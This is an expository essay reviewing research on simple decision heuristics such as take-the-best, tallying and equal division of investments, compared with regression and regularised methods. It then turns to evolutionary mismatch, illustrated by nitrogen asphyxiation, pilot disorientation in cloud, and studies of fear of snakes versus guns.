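Take-the-best, the rule of following the single best cue that separates two options, is the best-studied heuristic of this kind. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) applied it to the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. This version starts with the recognition heuristic, so a person who has heard of only one of two cities chooses that one as the larger, and a person who has heard of neither guesses. People who have heard of both compare them cue by cue, treating a feature as absent if they don't know whether a city has it.

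Here is the rule applied to Cologne and Düsseldorf, using figures from the early 1990s.

| Cue | Validity | Cologne | Düsseldorf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no | go on |
| Former exposition site | 91% | yes | yes | go on |
| Team in the top football league | 87% | yes | no | stop and choose Cologne |
| State capital | 77% | no | yes | ignored |

Cologne was indeed larger, with about 954,000 inhabitants to Düsseldorf's 576,000. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's full list has nine cues, but the five missing from the table are all less valid than the football cue, so a person using take-the-best would not reach them. Someone who counted all nine would have found five in favour of each city and had to guess. Take-the-best also makes mistakes, such as picking Nuremberg over Essen, again because of football, although Essen had some 133,000 more inhabitants.

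The rule takes little effort to use, but someone has to put the cues in order first. Working out the order from scratch for these cities would take 30,627 comparisons, because nine cues must be checked on each of 3,403 pairs. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge a similar problem with a simple procedure for heart attack patients. A doctor asks at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm, to decide whether a patient is at high risk. The procedure classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods, but building such a procedure can take a lot of computing. People who don't know which cues are best can use a variant described by Gigerenzer and Brighton, which stops as soon as two cues favour the same option. This variant works well when cues are easy to look up.

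### One reason against many

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on simulated people, who recognised different numbers of cities and knew different amounts about them. They compared it with five methods that combine all the cues, including tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, and multiple regression, a statistical method that weights each cue to fit known cases as closely as possible and adds up the weighted cues. Take-the-best matched or beat all five methods.

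The simulation also produced a less-is-more effect, in which people who recognised fewer cities could be more accurate. Someone who has heard of all 83 cities but knows nothing else about them must guess every time and will be right about half the time. Someone who has heard of only half the cities can use recognition in about half of the pairs. If recognition is right in 80 per cent of those pairs, that person will be right in about 65 per cent of all pairs (half of 80 plus half of 50). The 80 per cent figure came from a survey of 26 students at the University of Chicago. The simulation used the same figure however many cities a person recognised, so the result depends on the names people learn later being as informative as those they learned first.

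These tests concerned one set of cities. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) then compared methods on 20 datasets, half of them from a regression textbook, on subjects such as house prices, dropout rates in Chicago high schools and the sleeping time of mammals. They fitted each method to one part of the data and tested it on the rest. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, regression fitted the first part best, but tallying and take-the-best predicted the new cases more accurately. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two used all the available cues, an average of 7.7. Todd and Gigerenzer report that on new cases take-the-best beat regression, tallying and a rule that tries cues in random order by at least two percentage points. Experienced decision theorists asked by Gigerenzer's group had consistently guessed that take-the-best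 would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

A gain of two percentage points means one more right answer in every 50, which is small but surprising for a rule that uses less than a third of the information. However, Parpart, Jones and Love explain in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that the researchers who ran the test first turned every measurement into a yes or a no by splitting it at the middle value. A house just above the middle in floor area counted the same as a mansion. All the methods used these reduced data, so the test doesn't show how well regression would have done with the actual floor areas.

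The amount of data also affected which method predicted better. Parpart and colleagues reanalysed the house prices, using 22 houses, 10 cues and all 231 possible pairs. Take-the-best predicted better when each method learned from 20 pairs, and regression predicted better when each learned from 100.

More powerful methods don't necessarily do better than regression on such problems. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a dispute over the German cities, in which other researchers compared take-the-best with a neural network and several other complex methods. Take-the-best did as well or better when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, and worse when they learned from more. But the researchers had also tested the methods on the cities they learned from, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton tested them only on new cities, take-the-best was more accurate at every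 sample size.

Take-the-best appears to be more accurate than complex methods because it ignores how the cues overlap. It ranks the cues once, by how well each works over all pairs of cities. A reasoner could instead choose each new cue by how well it works on the pairs that earlier cues, such as the football cue, failed to separate. This fits known cases better, but each choice is based on fewer pairs and so depends more on chance. When Brighton changed take-the-best in this way, its predictive accuracy fell to about that of the complex methods.

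### Dividing money equally

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose the mix of investments with the best balance of expected return and risk. When he invested for his own retirement, he used a simpler rule and divided his money equally among the investments on offer. This is the 1/N rule, where N is the number of investments.

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study by Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009), which compared equal division with 14 methods designed to find the best mix, including Markowitz's, on seven investment problems. Each of the 14 methods used ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the next month, then repeated this a month at a time until the data ran out. Equal division used no data. It ranked first of the 15 on certainty equivalent return, the guaranteed return that an investor would consider as good as the risky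 one. It ranked second on turnover, which measures how much buying and selling a method requires, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, the return above that of a safe asset divided by the risk. None of the 14 methods consistently earned better returns than equal division.

For 25 investments, the calculation needs 25 expected returns, 25 measures of risk, and 300 measures of how pairs of investments move together. Ten years of data provides only 120 months of prices for making these 350 estimates. Small errors in the estimates can lead to very different portfolios. Equal division has no variance of this kind because it gives the same answer whatever the past prices were.

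Dividing money equally among the available funds has a bias that depends on which funds are listed. Someone who chooses from nine share funds and one bond fund will put 90 per cent of the money in shares, and someone offered five of each will put in half, although shares are equally risky for both. The study is good evidence that estimating the best mix is hard, but it doesn't show that equal division is sensible for every list of funds.

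### Where simple rules do well

The success of take-the-best depends partly on how cues relate to one another. Suppose that two options are equally likely to be right, and that three independent cues are right 75, 70 and 70 per cent of the time. The best cue favours one option, with odds of 3 to 1, and the other two favour its rival, with odds of about 2.33 to 1 each. Independent odds multiply, so the two weaker cues together give odds of about 5.4 to 1, and the rival is more likely to be right. Take-the-best still follows the best cue, so it is right 75 per cent of the time overall, while going with the majority would be right about 80 per cent of the time.

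The result is different if one cue dominates. If the best cue is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1, and the two weaker cues together cannot overturn it. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a proof that take-the-best is the best possible rule when cues are independent and each cue outweighs all the later ones combined.

Ignoring weaker cues can also improve accuracy when cues overlap. Suppose the best cue is right 75 per cent of the time, and two weaker cues, each right 70 per cent of the time, always agree because they reflect the same fact. For example, a city may have both an express train stop and a large station because it lies on a main railway line. Together, the weaker cues provide no more evidence than one of them, with odds of 2.33 to 1, so the best cue outweighs them with odds of 3 to 1. Someone who counts cues will count the same evidence twice and choose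 wrongly more often than not when the weaker cues disagree with the best one.

These calculations assume that people know how valid each cue is. When they have to learn this from a few cases, take-the-best may not predict best even if one cue dominates the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated an environment with independent cues, each of which dominated those after it. Take-the-best had no bias in this environment, yet it predicted less well than the version that reconsiders the order of cues after each tie. In another simulated environment, where the cues overlapped heavily, take-the-best did better. In both cases, the less accurate method did worse almost entirely because its variance was higher.

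Scarce or noisy data generally favour simple rules, because scarcity and noise both increase the variance of flexible methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton report earlier research finding that tallying does well when even the best weighting of the cues would explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. An unstable environment has a similar effect to scarce data, since cases from before a change may be of little use after it. But a simple rule can also become outdated if it relies on a particular cue.

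Complex methods work better when there are many observations from a stable world, and when several independent cues each carry substantial weight. These conditions are not particular to either the distant past or the present. People in hospitals and stock markets also face scarce data, overlapping cues and unexpected change. The complexity of a modern decision is therefore no evidence that a simple rule will do badly, and it may even favour the rule if people have to estimate more quantities than their data allow.

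### Ignoring information or giving it less weight

Ordinary regression is a weak competitor when data are scarce. Statisticians often add a penalty to keep the weights from growing large on thin evidence. This is called regularisation. A common form, ridge regression, chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

sum of squared errors on known cases + θ × sum of squared weights

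When θ is zero, the method is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and respond less to chance patterns in the sample. This adds some bias but lowers variance, and Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves mention the method as an example of how bias can help. A fairer test of heuristics is therefore whether ignoring information works better than giving it less weight.

Parpart and colleagues studied this question by treating the penalty as a Bayesian prior, an assumption held before seeing the data. In their first model, the prior fixes the direction of each cue. Having a top football team, for example, can count only as evidence that a city is large, never against it. As the prior grows stronger, the data have less influence on the weights, which shrink and become more nearly equal. Only the relative size of the weights matters when choosing between two options, so with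 an infinitely strong prior the model simply counts the cues, which is tallying. In their second model, the prior says that cues do not overlap. If this prior is infinitely strong and the model follows the single strongest cue, the result is exactly take-the-best. In both models, a prior with no strength gives ordinary regression.

Parpart and colleagues then tried priors of intermediate strength on the same 20 datasets. In both models, an intermediate prior predicted best on every dataset, and in the first model this held for training samples of 10, 20 and 115 comparisons. Tallying did worse than regression when both had the directions of the cues in advance. Parpart and colleagues conclude that tallying's earlier success came from cases where regression had estimated a cue's direction wrongly. They argue that heuristics do well because their strong assumptions roughly match the structure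 of the environment, and that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy.

This is strong evidence against the idea that ignoring information is an advantage in itself. But the best point on a scale that includes the heuristics must do at least as well as they do, and a person making a prediction doesn't know in advance where that point is. Finding it requires data, which are scarce in the cases where heuristics do well. Parpart and colleagues also rely on a guarantee that Bayesian inference makes the best use of any sample, which holds only if the prior is correct. Brighton argues that much real uncertainty cannot be expressed in probabilities. If so, nobody can say which prior is correct, and the only way to judge methods is to compare how well they predict.

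Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, examined what happens when the strength of the prior is badly chosen. They used the same 20 datasets, with 50 comparisons for training. Ridge regression did well overall, but it lost accuracy when the penalty was too large, because every cue then had a weight of nearly zero. On a dataset about obesity, its accuracy fell to the level of chance. The researchers therefore built versions that pull the weights towards those of tallying or take-the-best, so that the heuristic serves as a first guess that enough evidence can override. These versions stayed accurate at every strength, because even an extreme penalty only turned them into a sensible heuristic. Pulling the weights towards a shuffled set of regression weights gave no such protection, so the success of the new versions depended on what the heuristics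 assume.

It is still unclear whether people ignore information or only give it little weight. Parpart and colleagues suggest that heuristics may match people's choices only because they closely resemble a more sophisticated strategy. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) offers some support for a middle position. In its experiment, people watched the parts of a system switch on at various times and inferred which parts caused others to switch on. The researchers modelled this with approximate Bayesian computation, which avoids calculating exact probabilities by comparing simple summaries of what happened with what each explanation predicts. A version that used only counts of events matched people's judgements as well as, or better than, both full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics. This doesn't show whether a fuller calculation would have made the judgements more accurate, because the researchers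 compared the models by how closely they matched people's judgements.

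## How a rule that worked stops working

Simple rules can do well in hospitals and stock markets, so a modern setting alone does not make a heuristic fail. Something the heuristic relied on must also have changed. When selection shaped the heuristic, evolutionary psychologists call this a mismatch, meaning that a trait that worked in its ancestral environment does harm because the environment has changed.

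Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, attribute mismatch to the speed of change. Adaptations typically take thousands of generations to evolve, but farming began about 12,000 years ago, or some 480 generations at 25 years each, and industry began about ten generations ago. Yong and colleagues do not count fear of a real threat or pain after a loss as mismatch. These feelings are unpleasant, but people had them in ancestral conditions too, and they may show that a mechanism is working properly.

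### Mismatch and other sources of error

The mismatch explanation for why people eat too much sugar is that selection favoured a taste for sweet things when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit or honey, whereas shops now sell people as much sugar as they can afford. According to Van Vugt, De Vries and Li (2020), in *Nudging evolutionary mismatched behaviors*, anyone who offers such an explanation must say what the taste is for, which cues trigger it and what it makes people do, then trace the harm to a difference between how it worked in the past and how it works now. Evidence that people prefer crisps to fruit would not be enough. The preference must also damage their health, and the resulting diseases must be much rarer among hunter-gatherers. Van Vugt and colleagues think that the case of sugar and fat passes this test.

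The man might also overeat for reasons unrelated to mismatch. Perhaps he can't add up the sugar in a day's meals in his head. His ancestors couldn't have done that either, and a limit on memory or calculation causes the same error in any environment where people face the same problem. Or perhaps his parents taught him that fruit juice contains hardly any sugar. He would then be following a badly learned rule, which better teaching could correct without any change in his genes or environment.

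An evolved response can also harm people even if the environment never changes, because what spreads their genes isn't always good for them. An urge to fight rivals, for example, could have spread if it gave ancestral men more children on average, even if it killed many of them young. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in a commentary in *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017), argues that quick, automatic thinking is geared more closely to spreading genes than slow deliberation is, because some of the mechanisms behind automatic thinking are older. The two usually lead to the same choice. When they conflict, Stanovich thinks people will do better on the whole if they override the automatic response.

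Anyone who claims a mismatch has to say who or what it harms. Yong and colleagues count very low birth rates among the results of mismatch. A couple who decide to have no children are doing badly by the standard of evolutionary fitness, but they may be getting exactly the life they want.

Van Vugt and colleagues also apply the word "mismatch" to changes within one lifetime. A child who was short of food in the womb may develop as if food will always be scarce, and become obese if it is plentiful. A habit of violently defending one's honour may bring respect in one country and a prison sentence in another. These cases have the same structure as evolutionary mismatch, but the change is recent, so they are not evidence about conditions in the distant past.

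### What a mechanism is for and what sets it off

Ground squirrels give one alarm call for hawks and others for snakes and predatory cats. They also give the hawk call when zoologists fly a hawk-shaped drone overhead. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber introduced two terms for such cases. A mechanism's proper domain is the set of inputs that selection shaped it to handle, which for this call is approaching birds of prey. Its actual domain is everything that triggers it, including the drone. Zoologists can map the actual domain by testing different shapes, but the proper domain is harder to establish because it depends on what happened to the squirrels' ancestors.

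A heuristic may do little or no harm when applied to inputs it did not evolve to handle. A squirrel startled by a drone is frightened only for a moment. A student who relies on recognition to guess that San Diego is larger than San Antonio is right, even though no ancestor faced such a question. So a critic of a modern habit needs to show more than that its setting is new.

Colour vision misleads people in some new settings. A green car looks green at noon and at sunset, although evening light is much redder, because the visual system corrects for the colour of the light. The same car looks brown under a sodium street lamp. Sunlight contains a broad mixture of colours at any hour, but a sodium lamp gives off mostly yellow light, so the paint has little green light to reflect.

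Stanovich reports that the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides used these lamps to warn researchers that anyone who studied colour vision only under sodium light would never find out how well it works. They think laboratory puzzles can be just as misleading about reasoning. Stanovich accepts the point about colour vision, but argues that if people's welfare depended on judging colours under sodium lamps, their excellent performance in daylight would help them little. He thinks modern institutions often put people in this position. For example, someone who disputes a health insurer's refusal to pay has to argue from abstract rules, and the details of their own story count for little. The two sides could agree about how a mechanism works and still disagree about which environment matters.

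### Changed cues, costs and feedback

Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, which exaggerate the colour, gloss, texture and size of a female. Suppose 100 females live along a road and a male approaches anything large, brown and shiny. Without bottles, this rule always leads him to a female. If people throw 300 bottles from their cars, it leads him to a female only 25 per cent of the time, although his eyesight and the rule are unchanged. In practice he does even worse, because he prefers the bottles.

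Yong and colleagues sort mismatches by what has changed. A cue may become stronger, like the beetle's, or weaker, as when frogs in city wetlands hear weaker choruses and breed less. Something else may replace the cue, as street lamps replace the moon for moths that steer by its light. Or the mechanism may respond to its cue as it always did but with worse results, as when thrushes follow their evolved flight behaviour and some die hitting glass buildings.

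A policy can also fail when the losses from errors change, even if the cue is as reliable as ever. Suppose a danger would do 10,000 units of harm and a signal has a 5 per cent chance of being real. If responding means raising an alarm, which loses 100 units, the response threshold is 1 per cent, as it was for the noise that might be a lion. If responding means stopping a production line, which loses 2,000 units, the threshold is 2,000 divided by 10,000, or 20 per cent. The table shows the total losses from 1,000 such signals.

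| Cost of one alarm | Response threshold | Loss from always responding | Loss from never responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 500 | 5% | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |

At the new cost, the old policy loses four times as much as ignoring every signal. A manager who keeps stopping the line may know that only one signal in 20 is real and be wrong only about when to act. But ignoring the signals still allows 50 disasters, so a better detector may be worth a lot of money. A perfect one would stop the line only 50 times, at a total cost of 100,000.

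The taste for sugar is probably another example of a rule that has stopped working. Sweetness is still a good sign of sugar, and sugar still supplies energy, but the value of the next mouthful has changed. It may have helped a hungry forager through a bad week, but it doesn't help someone who has already eaten enough.

Yong and colleagues also suggest that people are wary of strangers partly because strangers once carried infections to which the local group had no resistance. People lost little by avoiding strangers when they seldom met any, but a city-dweller who avoids them may lose friends, customers or a job. This is a hypothesis, since people can also learn to distrust strangers from their families or the news. A tendency like this misleads people only if it doesn't adjust when its consequences change. The Zurich experiment on unequal stakes suggests that people can adjust at least some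 of their choices quickly.

Other rules depend on consequences that arrive soon enough for people to learn from them. Someone who eats bad mussels is ill within hours and avoids mussels afterwards. A builder who breathes in asbestos dust doesn't feel sick that evening but may develop cancer decades later. The builder can still learn from sickness, but this sickness comes too late for the lesson to prevent the harm.

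### When other people plant the cue

Discarded beer bottles fool beetles by accident, but someone who stands to gain from another person's rule has a reason to find out which cue triggers it and to put that cue where it benefits them most. Stanovich calls an environment benign if it contains useful cues that people have learned through practice and nobody in it adjusts their behaviour to exploit those who rely on quick, automatic responses. An environment is hostile if it offers no usable cues, so that people fall back on something only weakly related to what they want to know, or if others arrange the cues for their own advantage. Stanovich's examples include advertisements, supermarket floors laid out to increase sales, and the extended warranty that a shop offers on a $150 gadget.

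If shoppers hear about brands only from satisfied friends, buying the brand they have heard of is a sensible rule. Once a manufacturer can pay to make its name familiar, recognition partly reflects its advertising budget. Advertisers also have more reason to make a brand familiar when more shoppers rely on recognition, whereas haze doesn't get thicker because people use it to judge distance. A rule that other people can exploit may therefore stop working because many people use it.

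People presumably had to deal with liars long before advertising existed, so an exploited cue is a case of mismatch only if something about the exploitation is new. The scale might be new, since a supermarket chain can test layouts in hundreds of shops and keep whichever sells most, while a shopper has only their own experience to go on.

Some critics say that psychologists pay too much attention to bias. Stanovich replies that nobody can know this without knowing how often people meet benign and hostile environments, and what they gain or lose by relying on quick responses in each. That is a good reply, but it weakens his own claim that the modern world is becoming more hostile to quick thinking, because nobody has counted how often people met these environments in the past either.

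### Suffocation without warning

Researchers know in detail how some of these rules fail. Nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air and is harmless when mixed with enough oxygen. Factories fill tanks and pipes with it to keep out oxygen, which could corrode the equipment or feed a fire. Because nitrogen has no colour or smell, nobody can tell by looking or sniffing whether a tank contains nitrogen or air.

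Anyone who holds their breath soon feels an urgent need to breathe, mainly because carbon dioxide is building up. According to *Acute dyspnea in the emergency department*, a clinical review, healthy people get this feeling when the pressure of carbon dioxide in their arteries rises only about 4 millimetres of mercury above its normal level of about 40. With carbon dioxide at its normal level and breathing restricted, people feel short of air only when oxygen falls from its normal 80 to 100 to below about 60.

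Rising carbon dioxide is usually a good cue that oxygen is falling. A swimmer under water, for example, uses up oxygen and produces carbon dioxide at the same time. The cue fails in a tank full of nitrogen, where a worker goes on breathing out carbon dioxide while taking in almost no oxygen. *Argon gas poisoning leading to persistent memory impairment*, a medical case report, reports that people who inhale inert gases breathe out more carbon dioxide than usual, which further weakens the early signs of danger.

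*Physiology of nitrogen* describes how the carotid bodies, small sensors in the neck, can produce a strong hunger for air when oxygen is low. People who have lost them through surgery can hold their breath for much longer. But in pure nitrogen this warning may come too late to help. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Hazards of Nitrogen Asphyxiation* (2003) warns that one or two breaths of air with too little oxygen can cause unconsciousness. At 4 to 6 per cent oxygen, a person falls into a coma in less than 40 seconds. At 12.5 per cent, a worker may have longer to get out but already has very poor judgement.

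The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, identified 85 nitrogen accidents that occurred in American workplaces between 1992 and 2002, killing 80 people and injuring 50. In 67 of them, workers in or around an enclosed space failed to detect the nitrogen. These figures cover only accidents that someone reported and the Board could trace. *Recent Nitrogen Fatalities Are a Vivid Reminder* (2021), a safety notice from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports 14 deaths from 2012 to 2020.

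About a tenth of the people who died in the 85 accidents reviewed by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board were trying to rescue someone. In 2005, workers at a refinery in Delaware wanted to retrieve a roll of tape from a reactor that operators were keeping full of nitrogen. One man tried to hook the tape with a wire, and then either fell in or climbed in. His foreman grabbed a ladder, went down after him and also died. The Board's *Confined Space Entry* (2006) concludes that the foreman's desire to help overwhelmed his experience and training. But the crew's work permit did not mention the nitrogen, so he may not have known what was in the reactor. Rescuers can usually see a danger such as fire or deep water, but nitrogen is invisible, and the foreman could see only his colleague lying five feet below.

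People sometimes learn to ignore a visible sign of danger. In January 2021, liquid nitrogen overflowed from a freezer at a poultry plant in Georgia and killed two maintenance workers. The cold gas made a white fog, and other workers noticed it when they came back from a break. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Liquid Nitrogen Release at Foundation Food Group* (2023), they took no action because they often saw fog in that room. About an hour later, one of them went to look. At least 14 employees then tried to investigate or help, and four of them died. The workers had learned on ordinary days that fog was harmless, so evolution doesn't explain that part of their mistake. It also doesn't explain why the company had not trained them for a nitrogen leak or installed an oxygen monitor in the room.

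### Feeling upright in cloud

Flying in cloud produces false sensations. According to *Impact of sickness induced by centrifugation on tilt perception*, the inner ear has two kinds of motion sensor: otoliths, which respond to gravity and straight-line acceleration, and semicircular canals, which respond to rotation. These sensors work well on the ground, and *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* says they fail in the air because they evolved for movement on the ground.

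In a properly flown turn, gravity and the force of the turn together press the pilot straight down into the seat. At a bank of 30 degrees, the pilot feels about 15 per cent heavier but still upright. The balance canals of the inner ear respond when the turn begins, but their signal fades if the turn continues at a steady rate. When the pilot levels the wings, the canals signal a turn in the opposite direction. *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* describes the resulting illusion, known as the leans, in which a pilot who is flying level feels tilted. A pilot who corrects for the feeling will roll back into the original turn.

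Acceleration is just as misleading, because the otoliths can't separate it from gravity. When an aircraft speeds up, the force that pushes the pilot back into the seat combines with gravity and feels like a backward tilt. For level flight at a steady acceleration, the size of the illusion is

apparent tilt = arctan (forward acceleration / acceleration due to gravity)

To a pilot, a forward acceleration of one fifth of gravity feels like a climb of about 11 degrees. Some pilots have reacted by pushing the nose down and flown into the ground or the sea. A clear view of the horizon normally prevents this.

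Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents*, analysed American accident reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. Between 2003 and 2021, disorientation played a part in 367 fatal accidents in general aviation (most flying outside the airlines and the armed forces), which killed 741 people. This was 7.4 per cent of fatal general aviation accidents, down from 15.6 per cent in the early 1970s, though the share rose between 2003 and 2021. In 161 of the accidents, the pilot had intended to fly by sight and entered cloud or other conditions that required instruments. Of these pilots, 127 had no instrument qualification.

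Baumgartner and colleagues found that 94 per cent of accidents involving disorientation were fatal, compared with 19 per cent of all accidents in general aviation. They note that investigators may be more likely to blame disorientation when the pilot has died and can't be interviewed, which would make the 94 per cent too high. Inner-ear errors also don't explain why the pilots were in cloud. Many had known about the weather before they took off.

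Stott (2013), in *Orientation and disorientation in aviation*, reports that in 85 per cent of military accidents involving disorientation, the pilots did not recognise that they were disoriented. Most of them had no reason to distrust what they felt. People often say that pilots in these accidents trusted their bodies over their instruments, which wrongly suggests that most of them noticed the conflict and made a bad choice. Stott also doubts that the defects of the inner ear deserve so much emphasis. People stay upright on the ground without thinking about it, but a pilot in cloud has to work out the aircraft's position consciously and may stop doing so.

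### From bodily signals to judgements

A worker who is breathing easily may conclude that the air is safe, and a pilot who feels upright may conclude that the wings are level. Unlike the responses of the carotid bodies and the inner ear, these conclusions are judgements, and each relies on a heuristic with a single cue that usually works. *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* stresses that disorientation can happen to people whose senses and thinking are normal. Errors of judgement can likewise arise when nothing is wrong with the person but the cue is no longer a reliable sign of the fact.

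Knowing about the problem doesn't change the sensation. Breathing would still feel easy to a chemist in a tank full of nitrogen, even one who understands the gas well. But the chemist can measure the oxygen instead of treating easy breathing as evidence of safe air. Pilots flying in cloud similarly rely on instruments instead of their sense of balance.

These cases are also unusually well understood. Researchers can identify the sensor, what it responds to and when that signal misleads. They can change oxygen and carbon dioxide separately to see which causes the hunger for air. The evolutionary explanation is still uncertain in places. The body also has to control carbon dioxide to keep its blood from becoming too acidic, so the warning of suffocation could be a by-product of that control.

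None of this shows that judgements about money, strangers or statistics work the same way. Psychologists often compare biases to optical illusions, but Stanovich argues that the comparison is only an illustration and that claims about judgement need their own evidence. One difference is that people can't adjust their inner ears by thinking about them, while the volunteers in Zurich changed their guesses when the stakes changed.

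Van Vugt and colleagues suggest that mismatch may explain many biases in judgement, such as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but they describe many claims of mismatch as working hypotheses. To support the mismatch explanation for loss aversion as well as the one for nitrogen, a researcher would have to identify which cue or cost has changed since the tendency evolved and show that people would choose well if it changed back.

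## Fear and the judgement of modern risks

Road crashes kill about 1.3 million people a year and snakebites between 80,000 and 140,000. Yet about 2.6 per cent of people have a phobia of snakes, and only 1.1 per cent have a phobia of driving. *Human emotional evaluation of ancestral and modern threats* (2024) gives these figures, taking the two phobia rates from separate surveys. Ohman and Mineka (2001) argue in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* that people evolved to fear what threatened their ancestors, such as predators and heights, more readily than the weapons and motorcycles that endanger them now.

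Misplaced fear could come from what people find frightening or from how likely they think a danger is, and the evidence for these two explanations is quite different.

### Learning to fear snakes

Ohman and Mineka propose that mammals have a "fear module", a system centred on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. It responds quickly and without conscious decision, and reasoning does little to stop it once it starts. They argue that people are born ready to learn a fear of snakes from very little experience, not that everyone is born with it. The psychologist Martin Seligman introduced this idea as "preparedness". Learning lets an animal adjust to whichever predators live nearby, but an animal that needed many close encounters to learn would probably die first.

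In the 1970s, Ohman's group tested this idea with pictures and electric shocks. Volunteers saw a picture for eight seconds and then received an uncomfortable but not painful shock. The researchers then showed the picture ten more times without a shock and measured how much the volunteers' skin sweated. If the picture showed something like a snake, a single shock was enough to keep them sweating through all ten showings. If it showed something like a house or a flower, even five shocks were not enough. Other volunteers received the same pictures and shocks at unrelated times and reacted less, so the shocks alone did not explain the reaction to snakes.

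Later experiments often failed to find this difference. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, counted 11 statistically significant results in 26 tests. In studies from outside Ohman's own group, the type of picture accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in responses. A typical experiment had 54 participants and a 27 to 54 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so many failures would be expected even if the effect is real. Del Giudice concludes that it probably is real, but may be too weak to explain phobias.

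Experiments on monkeys give stronger support. In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears* describes laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys that learned to fear snakes just by watching videos of wild monkeys reacting to them, and were still afraid three months later. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka then edited such videos so that the frightened monkey seemed to be looking at flowers, and monkeys that watched these did not learn to fear flowers. Both groups saw the same display of fear, so the monkeys were more ready to learn a fear of snakes than of flowers.

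Young children also notice snakes quickly. In *Detecting the Snake in the Grass*, preschool children picked out a snake from eight other pictures faster than they picked out a flower, a frog or a caterpillar. In *Superior detection of threat-relevant stimuli in infancy*, babies of 8 to 14 months responded faster to snakes than to flowers. Few babies have had a bad experience with a snake. But a baby could notice a snake quickly because of its shape, without being afraid of it.

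### Snakes against guns

All these experiments compare snakes with harmless things, so they can't show whether people respond to ancient dangers or to dangers of any age. Brosch and Sharma (2005) therefore added modern dangers in *The Role of Fear-Relevant Stimuli in Visual Search*. Students saw grids of four or nine pictures and pressed a key to report whether all the pictures belonged to one category or one was different. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, that 54 students took to spot the odd picture.

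| Odd picture | Grid of four | Grid of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Snake or spider | 1,137 | 1,128 |
| Gun or syringe | 1,134 | 1,138 |
| Flower or mushroom | 1,291 | 1,395 |
| Cup or mobile phone | 1,163 | 1,210 |

The students took longer to find harmless things among nine pictures than among four, as expected if they checked the pictures one by one. They took no longer to find snakes and spiders in the larger grids, as the theory of a fear module predicts. However, they found guns and syringes just as quickly, though our ancestors never faced these threats.

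Brosch and Sharma note that the theory could still be right. The students may have found guns more threatening than snakes, which could have hidden a special advantage for snakes. Zsido, Csatho and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Does Threat Have an Advantage After All?* by using snakes and guns that participants rated as equally threatening. Participants touched targets hidden in photographs of forests and streets. Averaged over all the scenes, they took 1.39 seconds to find a snake, 1.40 to find a gun, 1.42 to find a pen and 1.43 to find a cat. People again found snakes and guns about equally fast, and only slightly faster than harmless things. This small advantage disappeared in a second experiment, which added spiders, scorpions, knives and syringes.

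Other studies have produced conflicting results. *The detection of fear-relevant stimuli* (2007) reports that people detected guns as efficiently as snakes, and both more efficiently than flowers, mushrooms and toasters. In *Guns N` Snakes*, 74 people responded faster to guns than to snakes, but they responded faster to snakes than to similar harmless animals, and no faster to guns than to similar harmless objects. Abado, Aue and Okon-Singer (2023), in *Spider vs. guns*, likewise found that people detected spiders faster than birds, but guns no faster than old mobile phones. The results therefore depend a great deal on which harmless pictures are used for comparison. Flowers are hard to pick out for reasons unrelated to danger, and one study cited by Brosch and Sharma found that people also spot kittens and rabbits quickly among plants.

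Even how quickly people find snakes may depend on the task. In *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024) scattered 32 objects across a screen and had people search for a snake or a rabbit, which was present in either half or a tenth of the displays. Across two preregistered experiments with 224 people in total, participants were slower and less accurate when searching for threatening targets. Most earlier experiments used only four to nine pictures in tidy grids and showed a threat at least half the time.

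The result for guns is a serious problem for the claim that people's attention is adapted to past dangers rather than present ones. If people notice a pistol as quickly as a viper, there is no mismatch to explain. Fear could still have an evolved basis, because selection could have produced a general capacity to learn what is dangerous and then look out for it. Ohman and Mineka accept that people can learn new fears, though they expect such fears to be harder to acquire and easier to lose. But a general capacity that works as well for pistols as for vipers gives no reason to expect misplaced fear.

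Search times are also an indirect measure of fear. Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, showed each of 119 people pictures of one type of threat (venomous snakes, heights, firearms or airborne disease) and measured changes in their skin caused by sweating. People reacted most often to heights and most strongly to heights and snakes, which suggests that ancient dangers have a slightly stronger effect. But responses to snakes and heights differed in several respects, so the age of a danger explains only part of the pattern. According to Scimex's *Are you more afraid of modern or ancestral threats?* (2026), the design also couldn't separate instinctive responses from conscious ones.

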